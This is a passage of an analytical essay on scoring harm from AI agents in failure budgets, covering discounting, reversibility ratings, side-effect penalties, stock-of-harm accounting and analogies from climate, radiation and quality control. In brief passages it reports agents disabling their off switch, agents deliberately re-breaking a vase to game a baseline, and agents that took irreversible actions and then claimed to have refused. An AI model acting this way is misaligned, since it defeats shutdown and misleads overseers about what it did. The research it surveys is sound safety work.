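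He tested the difference in his own climate model. With his usual assumptions, the best price for carbon emissions in 2005 was $17.12 a ton. Reducing ρ to 0.1% and leaving α at 1 raised it to $159. When he kept ρ at 0.1% but raised α to 2.25 to fit market data, the price fell back to $19.55. We can therefore give future people's welfare almost full weight and still discount their money heavily, if they are much richer and extra money matters much less to them.

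Nordhaus also showed that a very low discount rate can justify spending a great deal now to prevent a small, permanent harm. In his example, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. Under the *Stern Review*'s assumptions, removing it today would be worth about $7 trillion, or 15% of a year's world consumption. Nordhaus considers this absurd, and adds that a near-zero rate makes present decisions extremely sensitive to speculation about the distant future.

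A failure budget would face the same difficulty if it counted all forecast harm in advance. One point of harm a year forever has a present value of about 14 points at a 7% discount rate, 33 at 3% and 71 at 1.4%. With no discounting, the total has no limit, so even this trivial harm would use up any budget. A company can avoid this problem by counting each year's harm when it happens. Social discounting is needed only to put a present value on future damage.

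The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a discount rate. Nordhaus wants a rate that fits observed saving and investment, while the *Stern Review* starts from how decision-makers ought to treat future people. Market behaviour seems a weak guide to how they ought to do so because, as the Mercatus Center points out, people are impatient only while they are alive. A customer may prefer a loss next year to the same loss today, but a company cannot infer from this how much a loss to somebody else's grandchildren should count.

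### When the right rate is uncertain

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to discount the distant future less. His main point is that one should average the discount factors (the weights w) rather than the rates.

If 3% and 7% are equally likely to be the right discount rate, 100 points of harm in 50 years are worth either 23 or three points today, an average of about 13. Averaging the rates first would give 5%, at which the harm is worth less than nine points. A single rate of 4.1% would give the 13 points. Over 200 years the equivalent single rate falls to 3.4%, and over longer periods it approaches 3%, because the high-rate case shrinks so quickly that the low-rate case eventually accounts for almost all of the average.

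Gollier, in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, objected that this rests on the arbitrary assumption that one should invest in any project with a positive expected net present value. He instead derived the rates from the Ramsey rule and found that Weitzman's conclusion broadly holds only under further assumptions about economic shocks. Gollier and Weitzman later served on a panel of 12 economists, including Nordhaus, that advised the US Environmental Protection Agency. In their summary, Cropper, Gollier and colleagues agreed that theory provides compelling arguments for a declining rate.

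Economists can agree that discount rates should decline over time and still disagree about the numbers. Cordes warns that the level and shape of a declining schedule are likely to depend heavily on assumptions about the uncertain rates. Despite his own argument, Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of the *Stern Review*'s very low rate, though he stressed that economists were much less sure of the right one than they tended to assume.

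For most software failures, a declining discount rate would make little difference. If the rate is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, harm C's later damage is worth about 1,862 points, almost the same as at a fixed 5%.

### Why health statisticians dropped discounting

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much healthy life people lose to different causes, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is roughly one lost year of healthy life. The study originally discounted future years at 3% and gave less weight to years lived in childhood and old age.

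These adjustments had a large effect on early deaths. Mathers and Stevens (2013), in *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011*, report that an infant's death counted as 33 DALYs and a death between the ages of 5 and 20 as about 36. The study's standard life expectancy was 80 years for boys and 82.5 for girls, and discounting alone reduces 82.5 years to about 30.

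The study's 2010 edition dropped both adjustments after a consultation with 21 philosophers, ethicists and economists, and the World Health Organization later did the same. The new WHO standard also assumes a life expectancy at birth of 92 years, so an infant's death now counts as about 92 DALYs. Most of the increase comes from dropping the two adjustments, and the rest from the longer assumed life expectancy.

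This is a useful precedent because the study, like a severity-weighted budget, adds up many kinds of harm on one scale. But it does not settle the ethical argument. Mathers and Stevens describe the new measure as easier to explain and use, and *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* also gives simplicity as the reason. The same review notes that discounting makes preventing 1,000 cases of heart disease this year count for more than preventing 1,000 cases in 30 years. At 3% a year, the later 1,000 cases would count as 412.

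A failure budget could record harm without discounting it and leave any discount to the decision about how to respond. Similarly, a health statistician can measure the years of life people lose without deciding how much to spend on preventing that loss.

### Which harms the arguments for discounting cover

The opportunity cost of money is a strong argument for discounting financial losses. If the company expects to owe customers $100,000 in 50 years and can earn 3% after inflation, it needs to invest only about $22,800 today. Spending the full $100,000 now to prevent the loss would be wasteful. But the argument holds only if someone sets the money aside and the victims can be found and compensated. It does not work for a death, and it is a poor argument for discounting harms like the flaw in harm C, where nobody has identified the victims in advance.

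The argument that future people will be richer also applies mainly to money. The *Stern Review* projected that consumption per person would grow from about $7,600 a year to $94,000 by 2200. Even after the 13.8% loss in its high-damage case, people would have $81,000 a year, and Nordhaus doubted that today's much poorer generation should sacrifice much to prevent that loss. But a victim may be poor even if the average person is rich, and higher incomes are no direct reason to discount pain or lost years of life.

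Some financial losses also grow with wealth. With an α of 1, losing 1% of consumption is equally bad for rich and poor people. If people come to depend on flawed code in proportion to their wealth, the growth of the loss cancels the αg term and only ρ remains. If harms build up until they damage institutions and markets, as some writers on AI risk fear, g may also be lower than expected.

Better repair technology is another reason to wait, but only for harm that people know about and can still repair. Nordhaus makes a related case for climate policy, where he would invest first in productive capital, including research into low-carbon technology, and cut emissions more sharply later. A company might similarly expect future tools to find and patch old flaws more cheaply. This argument doesn't cover damage that happens before the tools arrive, and attackers may have better tools too. It also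 makes more sense to include lower repair costs in the damage estimate than to raise the discount rate, which would discount irreparable harm as well.

These arguments are reasons to give future losses less weight. None of them supports recency decay, because the $2 million is no longer a future loss once the attack in harm C has happened.

### The four premises together

The hypothetical company's books record 61 of the 2,661 points of eventual harm, or about 2%. Harm A accounts for 60 of the recorded points, and harms B and C account for only one, although they eventually cause 2,601 points of harm.

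The table shows the effect of changing the rules. The company weights each charge for time once, when it enters the charge. In the 3% row, however, the later damage is valued as of the day the agent wrote the flaw.

| Rules | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 60 | 0 | 1 | 61 |
| Every small error counts | 60 | 600 | 1 | 661 |
| Harm C scored by expected damage | 60 | 0 | 21 | 81 |
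| Later damage added, 90-day half-life | 60 | 0 | 32 | 92 |
| Later damage added, 3% a year | 60 | 0 | 1,915 | 1,975 |
| Later damage added in full | 60 | 0 | 2,001 | 2,061 |
| Every small error and all later damage | 60 | 600 | 2,001 | 2,661 |

One change is enough to count harm B, but counting the later damage from harm C takes at least two. The company has to be able to raise the score after the first report, and the account has to stay open long enough for it to do so. Either change alone leaves the total at 61. Even with both, recency decay could remove almost all of that later damage from the total. Discounting makes no difference to the total in the original budget because the other rules already exclude all the damage it would reduce.

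The gap also depends on what is assumed about the harms. Harm C is an unlucky case. If attackers exploit only one such flaw in 100, the expected total for a period like this one is 681 points rather than 2,661, and harm B accounts for 600 of the 620 points missing from the books. If the attack came within the first 90 days, the company would not need a longer window, but it would still have to update the score.

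Prompt discovery would shrink the gap further. If the company corrected harm B after a week, at about 47 points, and someone found harm C's flaw before the attacker did, the eventual damage would be about 108 points plus the cost of the patches. The books would record 61 of those points under the existing rules. A company whose failures were nearly all outages would have almost no gap. These figures are invented, so they show how the four premises interact but not how much harm a real budget would miss.

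## Scoring incidents by how far they can be reversed

One way to correct scores that are too low is to deduct more points for incidents that nobody can undo. The hypothetical budget currently deducts the same one point for a $1,000 overcharge that the company refunds the next morning and for a $1,000 failure that leaves an exploitable flaw in shared code.

Reversibility depends on how fully someone can restore the earlier state, how long that takes, how much it costs, and who bears the cost. A bank that wrongly closes an account may be able to reopen it within a day at almost no expense. But if the customer missed a rent payment in the meantime, they might not agree with the bank that the mistake was reversible.

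### Undoing an action and undoing its effects

An AI agent might delete a backed-up file, email a client the wrong price, or post a patient's record on a public website.

| Event | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | How long does it take? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted file with a backup | Yes, apart from changes since the backup | Minutes or hours | The company |
| Email with a wrong price | No, but a correction can limit the effects | Minutes, or longer if the client has acted on it | The company and perhaps the client |
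| Leaked patient record | No | Never | Mostly the patient |

A company that has published a patient's record on its website can take it down in seconds. That undoes the publication, but people who have read or copied the record still have the information.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the responsible party must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A backup meets only the first condition, so it cannot undo a leak.

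Restoring a backup can also erase work that people have done since it was saved. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later change. A procedure that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both changes affected the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

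Some actions can only be compensated for, which falls between full reversal and none. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give as examples correcting an email after sending it and cancelling a ticket for a fee. They point out that once an agent has taken such a step, better planning cannot remove the burden of compensating for it. Only different tools can, such as a booking system that allows free cancellation.

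### Measuring what an agent can no longer reach

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. Researchers in the field have tried to measure irreversibility without listing every possible kind of damage. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly gains nothing by avoiding a vase in its path, so the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent closes off possibilities.

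Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the agent's current state, s, with a baseline state, s′, in which it had done nothing. Let R(s; x) be 1 if the agent can get from s to some other state x, and 0 if it cannot. With N possible states, the penalty is

relative reachability penalty = (1/N) × the sum over all x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

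This is the share of all states that the agent could have reached after doing nothing but can't reach now. A discounted version gives a lower R to states that take longer to reach.

An agent on a two-by-two grid starts in the top left and has to get to the bottom right. A vase stands in the top right and breaks if the agent steps there, while the bottom left is empty. There are seven possible states, three with the vase intact, because the agent can't be on the vase's square without breaking it, and four with it broken. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all seven. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only the four in which the vase is broken, so the penalty is 3/7, or 0.43. The route through the empty square is just as short and has no penalty, since the agent can walk back.

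Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of other goals besides its task. Let Qᵢ(a) be the best score it could still achieve on goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(∅) the best score after doing nothing for one step. Then

penalty = the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|.

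They divide this by the sum of the Qᵢ(∅), so that the units of the scores don't matter, and multiply by a number λ that sets how cautious the agent should be.

On the same grid, suppose there are three other goals, each worth one point if the agent achieves it by the end: standing in the bottom left, having an intact vase, and having a broken vase. After doing nothing, the agent could still achieve any of them, so the scores are 1, 1 and 1. After breaking the vase, they are 1, 0 and 1. The penalty is 1, or 1/3 after scaling. With Turner and colleagues' usual λ of 0.67, this subtracts about 0.22 from the agent's reward. If the task is worth 1, the agent will break the vase only if there is no way around it.

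The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains count as well as losses. This matters if the agent can disable its own off switch. The agent can achieve more if it stays on than if it is shut down, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch.

### What the early experiments found

Both groups tested their measures on small grids, where the choice of baseline strongly affected the results. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with a relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt, because letting the customer eat it would have been irreversible.

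A baseline in which the agent had never acted caused a different problem. Agents rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt often saved it, collected the reward and put it back to break, which brought the world closer to the baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removed both problems.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests, and an ordinary agent failed three of them. Attainable utility preservation passed all five when the agent had a perfect model of its environment, but a version without a model disabled its off switch. Relative reachability with the older baseline failed two. As few as five randomly chosen goals produced cautious behaviour, which suggests that damage to one goal tends to damage many others.

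These measures are attractive for a failure budget because an action can be scored before it does any damage. Krakovna and colleagues also account for delay. If an agent puts an intact vase on a moving belt, they compare two imagined futures in which the agent takes no further action, and the vase breaks only in the one where the agent put it on the belt. Harm C has the same structure, since the attack follows if the agent writes the flaw and nobody does anything more.

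But the calculation needs a model that predicts the attack, and it discounts later steps. If each step were a day and the discount factor were 0.99, everything from day 540 onwards would get about 0.4% of the total weight. Krakovna and colleagues also acknowledge that exact relative reachability is intractable beyond simple grids. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a driverless car would crash without steering, spilling coffee inside it looks harmless by comparison.

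### Reversibility ratings for working agents

Work from 2026 mostly replaces these calculations with labels on the tools that agents use. Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. Their draft register covers 536 tools. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 are rated irreversible and only 31 restorable. These counts don't measure how often agents use each tool or how often a use goes wrong.

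*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded score instead. Before an agent acts, a program searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and scores each step between 0 (irreversible) and 1. People set the weights behind these scores by hand, including how much a loss such as a cancellation fee should reduce the score. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. In tests with six models on three kinds of customer service task, average performance rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task. It often fell for the stronger models, and the tests did not measure how much harm the program prevented.

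Other systems make more actions reversible. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes returning an agent's working context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint while keeping a memory of what went wrong. Zhai and colleagues tested rolling back only to the first conflicting action when users change their minds partway through a task. This wasted 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the results were about as good. The experiment used simulated tools.

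Labels on tools are more useful for preventing incidents than for scoring them, because they describe what could go wrong, and a failure budget has to count what actually happened. A reviewer could still use the labels as default ratings for incidents, so that the company doesn't have to rate each one from scratch.

### Why an irreversible choice deserves extra weight

Economists have a reason to treat irreversible choices differently from reversible ones, even when the expected damage is the same. Waiting can be best, even though it has drawbacks, when a choice is irreversible, its benefits are uncertain, and more information may arrive. This argument goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974).

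Suppose the hypothetical company could publish an archive of customer conversations. Publishing now earns $20,000 in the first year. At the end of that year, the company will learn whether outsiders can identify the customers. If they can't, the archive earns another $100,000. If they can, leaving it public costs $120,000. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the sums leave out discounting for simplicity.

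| Choice | If the company can withdraw every copy free of charge | If it cannot withdraw the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20,000 + ½ × 100,000 = $70,000 | 20,000 + ½ × 100,000 − ½ × 120,000 = $10,000 |
| Wait a year, then decide | ½ × 100,000 = $50,000 | ½ × 100,000 = $50,000 |

If the company can withdraw the archive, waiting gains nothing and loses the first year's $20,000, but if it can't, waiting is better by $40,000. Reversibility can also be partial. If withdrawing every copy cost $40,000, publishing now would be worth $50,000, the same as waiting.

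A company that overlooked the chance to learn would publish now, because publishing now is worth $10,000 and never publishing is worth nothing. Economists call the value of learning before an irreversible choice quasi-option value. Here it is $50,000, because waiting is worth $50,000 with the information and nothing without it. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes this from the Dixit–Pindyck option value used in investment theory, which is the gain from being able to postpone the decision at all. Here that gain is $40,000.

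The argument has limits. According to the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the uncertainty, and it can mean missing an opportunity. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the original result covers all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise linearly. Later economists doubted that it extended much further, but Narain and colleagues argue that it does and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

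Option value also applies only to choices that are still open, and a company has already lost the option by the time it logs an incident. The prospect of a higher charge can still give developers a reason to test longer before they let an agent do something permanent. But the example doesn't support making that charge a multiple of the immediate damage, because publishing the archive does no damage in the first year, so the charge would be zero.

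### Weights of 1, 3 and 10

Nevertheless, the simplest way to add reversibility to a budget is to multiply each incident by a weight. Suppose the company uses a weight of 1 if it can restore the earlier state, 3 if it can restore it only partly or at considerable cost, and 10 if it cannot restore it at all. The outage gets a 1 because engineers restored the service the same day. Harm B also gets a 1 because the company can refund each $20, while harm C gets a 10 because the company cannot undo it.

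| Harm | Original points | Weight | New charge | Eventual damage in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: outage | 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| B: small repeated error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 600 |
| C: flaw in shared code | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2,001 |
| Total | 61 | | 70 | 2,661 |

The service still passes with 30 points to spare. Harm C uses only a tenth of the budget. Harm B stays at zero whatever its weight. Even if the company multiplied each error's score by 10 before applying the logging threshold, the result would be 0.2 points, too few to log.

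The outage's rating matters far more than the flaw's. If a reviewer rated the outage 3 because engineers had restored the service but customers could not get back the afternoon they lost, it would use up 180 points and halt releases. A scheme meant to catch irreversible harm would then have its largest effect on the most ordinary kind of failure.

Raising the top weight isn't a good solution either, because a weight can only multiply damage that somebody has already seen. A weight of 21 would give harm C the right expected damage if attackers exploit one such flaw in 100. But if the service sent $60,000 to a fraudster and no bank could recover it, the same weight would score the loss at 1,260 points even though it will never grow.

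### A minimum charge or a separate limit

The company could set a minimum deduction of, say, 25 points for any irreversible incident, however little damage it had done so far. The deduction for Harm C would then be 25 points. Alternatively, the company could leave the points alone and set a separate limit, such as two irreversible incidents per 90 days. A third in that period would halt releases even if most of the budget remained.

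Harm C alone would not halt releases under any of these rules. The rules differ in how many similar flaws the company could log in the same period as the outage before it had to halt releases.

| Rule | Charge for one flaw like harm C | Flaws allowed alongside the outage | Expected later damage from those flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 1 | 40 | $800,000 |
| Weights of 1, 3 and 10 | 10 | 4 | $80,000 |
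| Minimum charge of 25 points | 25 | 1 | $20,000 |
| Separate limit of two | 1 | 2 | $40,000 |

The last column assumes, as before, that attackers exploit one flaw in 100 and cause $2 million of damage.

A minimum charge counts outages and irreversible failures toward the same total, so a company with few outages could have more irreversible failures and stay within its budget. A separate limit on irreversible failures prevents this. It also means the company doesn't have to decide how much of the budget a leaked medical record should use. But a separate limit depends on how the company counts incidents, which the wiki episode showed to be unstable.

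Both rules need a narrow definition of "irreversible". An email sent to the wrong person is irreversible, and an agent that completes 10 million tasks a month may send several such emails that do no harm. At 25 points each, five of them would exceed the whole budget. The company would do better to apply the rule only to listed events, such as leaks of personal data, deletion of unique records and flaws in code that others use. It could base each minimum on the expected damage for that type of event, which would be about 21 points for harm C. Neither rule helps with harm B.

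The EU AI Act is little help as a model. Its "serious and irreversible" test limits which disruptions of critical infrastructure count, without weighting them by how far they can be reversed. On a strict reading, a long power cut that engineers eventually repaired in full might not qualify under this test. The Act does treat qualifying disruptions as urgent, and Sidhu and colleagues note that companies must report them within two days, compared with ten for a death. A budget that copied the Act's wording would deduct nothing for a reversible disruption, however expensive.

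### Is anything fully reversible?

Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time is linear. Customers cannot get back the afternoon of the outage, for example. If the company took this literally, it would give every incident a weight of 10, which would make the numbers larger without showing which incidents are harder to reverse.

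In practice, the company should list what it has to restore. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent created a database table and the testers deleted it. A small, empty internal table remained, so the database was not exactly as before, but no user would have lost anything. For a bank account, the list might be the balance, the fees and the customer's credit record. The company should write the list before an incident, because afterwards it will be tempted to leave out whatever it cannot restore.

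The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much effects would fade on their own and how much people could reverse them if they tried. This view fits the three-level scale better than a yes-or-no view does, but someone still has to decide where each level begins.

### When nobody knows yet

A harder problem is that the company often has to rate an incident before it knows how reversible the harm is. Harm C was given a weight of 10, but a reviewer who did not know about the flaw would probably have given the incident a 1. A reviewer who knew about the flaw might also have given it a 1, because patches could still have removed the flaw at any time before the attack.

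The same action can be reversible in one setting but not another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. A register that gives "close tab" a single rating will therefore be wrong for some users.

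Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible. This is sensible before an agent acts, when the usual result is a request for permission. In a failure budget, the same default would deduct the maximum amount for every poorly understood incident, and releases might halt over failures that turned out to be trivial.

Better prediction would help only if someone acted on it in time. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested learning agents on simulated manipulation tasks in which some mistakes were permanent. They could accurately predict whether an agent could recover, but their safety system succeeded mostly when the agent could still avoid the permanent mistake.

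### Repairs that are easy one at a time

In Harm B, errors that are each reversible can become irreversible together. The company can correct any one error by finding the customer and refunding $20. If each review takes ten minutes, as in the earlier example, 30,000 errors take 5,000 hours. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week has about 514 hours in a 90-day period, so the company would need almost ten full-time reviewers to keep up with new errors. With five, it would fall about 15,000 errors further behind every period, even though each error would still have a weight of 1.

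Mistakes can also get harder to repair as people build on them. A wrong entry in a client's accounts is simple to correct on the same day, but after a year it may also appear in tax returns, loan applications and other people's books.

Rating a series by its least reversible part, as Kang and colleagues do, would not reveal this. A series of 30,000 errors that each score 0.95 would get the same rating as a single one. Their rule suits a short sequence of steps, where one permanent step can spoil the whole. For harm B, the company would have to rate the total and compare it with the number of repairs it can make.

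### Who decides that the harm is undone?

If reversible incidents count less against a company's failure budget, the company has a reason to describe its incidents as reversible. Honest mistakes can also make incidents seem more reversible than they are. When a reviewer rated 148 tools from Waghmare and Sufi's register, 67 received a less reversible rating than their draft label and only six received a more reversible one. This is weak evidence that the draft labels were too optimistic, because the reviewer was one of the paper's two authors and approved most of the ratings in batches that an AI system had proposed.

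The practical tests are more convincing. The register's recommended command for undoing an agent's saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, worked in ordinary cases. But if a colleague had saved another change since, the command removed the colleague's change from the current version and left the agent's in place, so an operator who ran it and reported success would have been wrong.

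An agent's own report is not enough either. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents carried out irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep logs of agents' actions and details of the tools they use, and make both available to investigators. An outside reviewer could use these records to check what an agent changed and whether anyone changed it back.

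The company could also require proof of repair before applying the lower deduction. For the listed types of event, it would deduct the full 25 points at first and return 24 once a reviewer had confirmed the repair. If someone found harm C's flaw early, the company could recover those 24 points by spending $5,000 on patches, provided every affected program was patched before an attacker reached it.

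## Tracking the accumulated stock of harm

If a company restores points only after someone has confirmed a repair, its budget begins to resemble a loan account, whose balance shows how much is still owed. Economists call such a balance a stock and the amount added per period a flow. The hypothetical budget limits a flow to 100 points per 90 days, and the count restarts at zero each period. A limit on the stock would cover all unrepaired harm, however old.

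### How the stock grows

The stock changes from one period to the next as follows:

next period's stock = this period's stock − repairs + new harm.

Harm B adds 600 points in 90 days, or 200 a month. Suppose some customers notice the error and complain, so each month the company refunds 10% of the losses outstanding at the start of the month.

| Month | Repaired during the month | Stock at the end | Event budget |
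|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 380 | 0 |
| 3 | 38 | 542 | 0 |
| 6 | 82 | 937 | 0 |
| 12 | 137 | 1,435 | 0 |
| Long run | 200 | 2,000 | 0 |

If the company had set a limit of 500 points on the stock, harm B would have breached it in the third month, while the event budget still showed zero.

The stock levels off at 2,000 points because repairing 10% of it each month then removes 200 points, the same amount that new harm adds. In general it settles at h/r, where h is the new harm per month and r is the share repaired each month. To keep harm B below 500 points for good, the company would have to refund 40% of the outstanding losses each month instead of 10%, or cut new errors to a quarter of their current rate. If nobody can repair the harm, r is zero and the stock grows by 2,400 points a year without levelling off.

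The accumulated harm remains after the errors stop. If engineers fixed the model at the end of the first year, it would still take about ten months of refunds at the same pace to bring the stock down from 1,435 points to 500.

The arithmetic is the same as for recency decay, which also removes a fixed share of the balance each month. A repair rate of 10% a month corresponds to a half-life of about six and a half months. But repair reduces the balance only when somebody pays the refunds. If the company wrote off 10% a month on the assumption that customers had probably been compensated by now, it would be applying recency decay again.

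Harm C is harder to track this way. An account of damage already done would show one point for it until day 540, just as the event budget does. The company would have to keep a second account, of unpatched flaws, in which harm C counts from the day someone finds it. Suppose the agent writes two such flaws a month and the company patches 5% of the outstanding ones each month. The stock would approach 40 flaws. If attackers would exploit one in 100, and each exploited flaw would cause $2 million of damage, the expected damage from that stock would be $800,000.

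### The carbon budget limits a total

The best-known limit on a stock comes from climate science. Peak warming depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide people emit in total, and much less on when they emit it. Scientists can therefore estimate how much more the world can emit before warming passes a given temperature, and this carbon budget does not reset each year.

The figures for 2026 show why the distinction matters. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Emissions from all sources, including deforestation, will still rise to 43.3 billion tonnes. According to *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, the project's researchers estimate that the world can emit 150 billion tonnes more if it is to limit long-term warming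 to 1.5°C. At the current rate, that budget would run out in less than four years. Even if emissions fell by 10% every year from this year's level, it would last only about half a year longer.

An AI company could be in a similar position. It might halve its model's error rate while use of the model triples, and report fewer errors per task every quarter while the unrepaired harm keeps growing. A limit on total unrepaired harm would reveal that growth.

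The analogy works best for harm that nobody can undo, such as leaked personal data, because carbon dioxide also stays in the atmosphere for a very long time. It works less well for harm B, where refunds can bring the total back to zero. Climate scientists also have one substance to measure and a well-tested relationship between the total and the damage, but nobody has either yet for any AI harm.

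### Radiation protection charges future harm in advance

Someone who inhales radioactive dust may keep receiving radiation from it for decades. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice underlies most national rules, therefore uses the committed dose. *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) explains that a person's dose for a year is the external radiation received in that year plus all the radiation that the year's intakes will deliver later. The calculation covers 50 years for adults and runs to age 70 for children.

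Suppose a worker inhales long-lived radioactive material every year, and each year's intake delivers 1 millisievert annually for the next 50 years. (The sievert is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for health risk.) The ICRP's limit for workers is 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years. If the employer counted only the radiation already received, it would record 1 millisievert in the first year, 2 in the second and so on. The worker would stay within the limit for more than 20 years, but by then the material from all the earlier intakes would already be in the body. Under the committed dose, each intake counts as 50 millisieverts in the year it occurs, so the first two reach the five-year limit of 100 millisieverts.

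This is a precedent for recording harm C's expected damage, 21 points, on the first day. The 50-year sum is also undiscounted, so radiation in the last year counts as much as radiation in the first.

In radiation protection, the ICRP publishes coefficients that convert an amount inhaled or swallowed into a committed dose, so employers don't have to estimate the future dose from each intake and defend their estimates. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) fixes the underlying models by convention for regulatory purposes, while acknowledging that they are imprecise. A regulator could similarly publish a table of charges, such as 20 points for an exploitable flaw in shared code, and revise it every few years. Companies would then have no reason to argue that their flaws were unusually safe.

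But the dose coefficients are based on decades of measurements of how the body absorbs and excretes each substance. Whether attackers find a flaw in an AI system depends on how many people are looking and what tools they have, and both can change within months. Harrison and colleagues also note that the committed dose is somewhat conservative for long-lived materials, while many other materials deliver most of their dose in the first year. A similar table for AI could set its coefficients too high or too low.

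### Adding up small deviations

Factories face a version of harm B whenever a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment. An ordinary control chart, called a Shewhart chart, checks each measurement separately and raises an alarm only if one falls more than three standard deviations from the target. A machine can make slightly wrong parts for a long time without producing a measurement that extreme.

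A cumulative sum chart adds the deviations together. Let yᵢ be measurement i, expressed as the number of standard deviations above the target. The running total is

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k),

and the chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit, h. The constant k is a small allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the size of the shift that the engineers want to detect. The total cannot fall below zero, so a run of good measurements doesn't build up credit to set against later bad ones. A second total does the same for deviations below the target.

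The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with a target of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh measurement, the true average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. None of the next eight measurements exceeds 65, the ordinary chart's upper limit, so that chart never raises an alarm. With an allowance k of 0.5 and an alarm threshold h of 5, the cumulative sum is 4.98 after the eleventh measurement. The twelfth measurement, 57.2, is unremarkable by itself, but it adds 1.43 − 0.5 and takes the total to 5.91, which is above the threshold.

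The chapter also compares how many measurements each chart needs, on average, before it raises an alarm.

| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Each point judged alone | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum chart detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 measurements, compared with about 44 for the ordinary chart, and it raises fewer false alarms. Suppose the hypothetical company checks a sample of its output every day, and harm B shifts the daily number of errors by this much. Harm B causes about 6.7 points of damage a day, so the company would discover it after about 69 points of damage with the cumulative sum chart and about 293 with the ordinary chart.

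The ordinary chart detects large shifts faster, so engineers often run both at once. A similar combination seems right for AI. A company can keep its event budget, which is good at catching outages, and add a second measure for slow harm. The chapter also describes how engineers, after restarting a process, can set the total to half the alarm limit instead of zero, in case the adjustment did not work. This cuts the average detection time for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 measurements to 6.4, with only slightly more frequent false alarms. A company could do the same after each attempt to fix its model.

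A cumulative sum measures departures from a target, not harm. If the service had made one error in every 1,000 tasks since its launch, and the company had accepted this as normal, the total would stay close to zero while customers lost $200,000 a month. Subtracting the allowance k doesn't compensate anyone, although it looks a little like subtracting repairs in the stock equation. A company can use the chart to detect a change, but someone still has to work out how much damage is outstanding.

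### Trend reports for medical devices

European law already requires some manufacturers to look for this kind of slow harm. Under Article 88 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the device's balance of benefits and risks and may expose people to unacceptable risk. They must compare the incidents with the frequency predicted in the device's technical documentation, and choose their statistical method and observation period in advance as part of their monitoring plan.

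No single event has to be serious, so a series like harm B could qualify if it involved a medical device and a risk to patients. Suppose the documentation listed an expected rate of one error in 2,000 tasks. Over 30 million tasks, the manufacturer would expect 15,000 errors, give or take a little over a hundred by chance, so it could not attribute 30,000 errors to bad luck.

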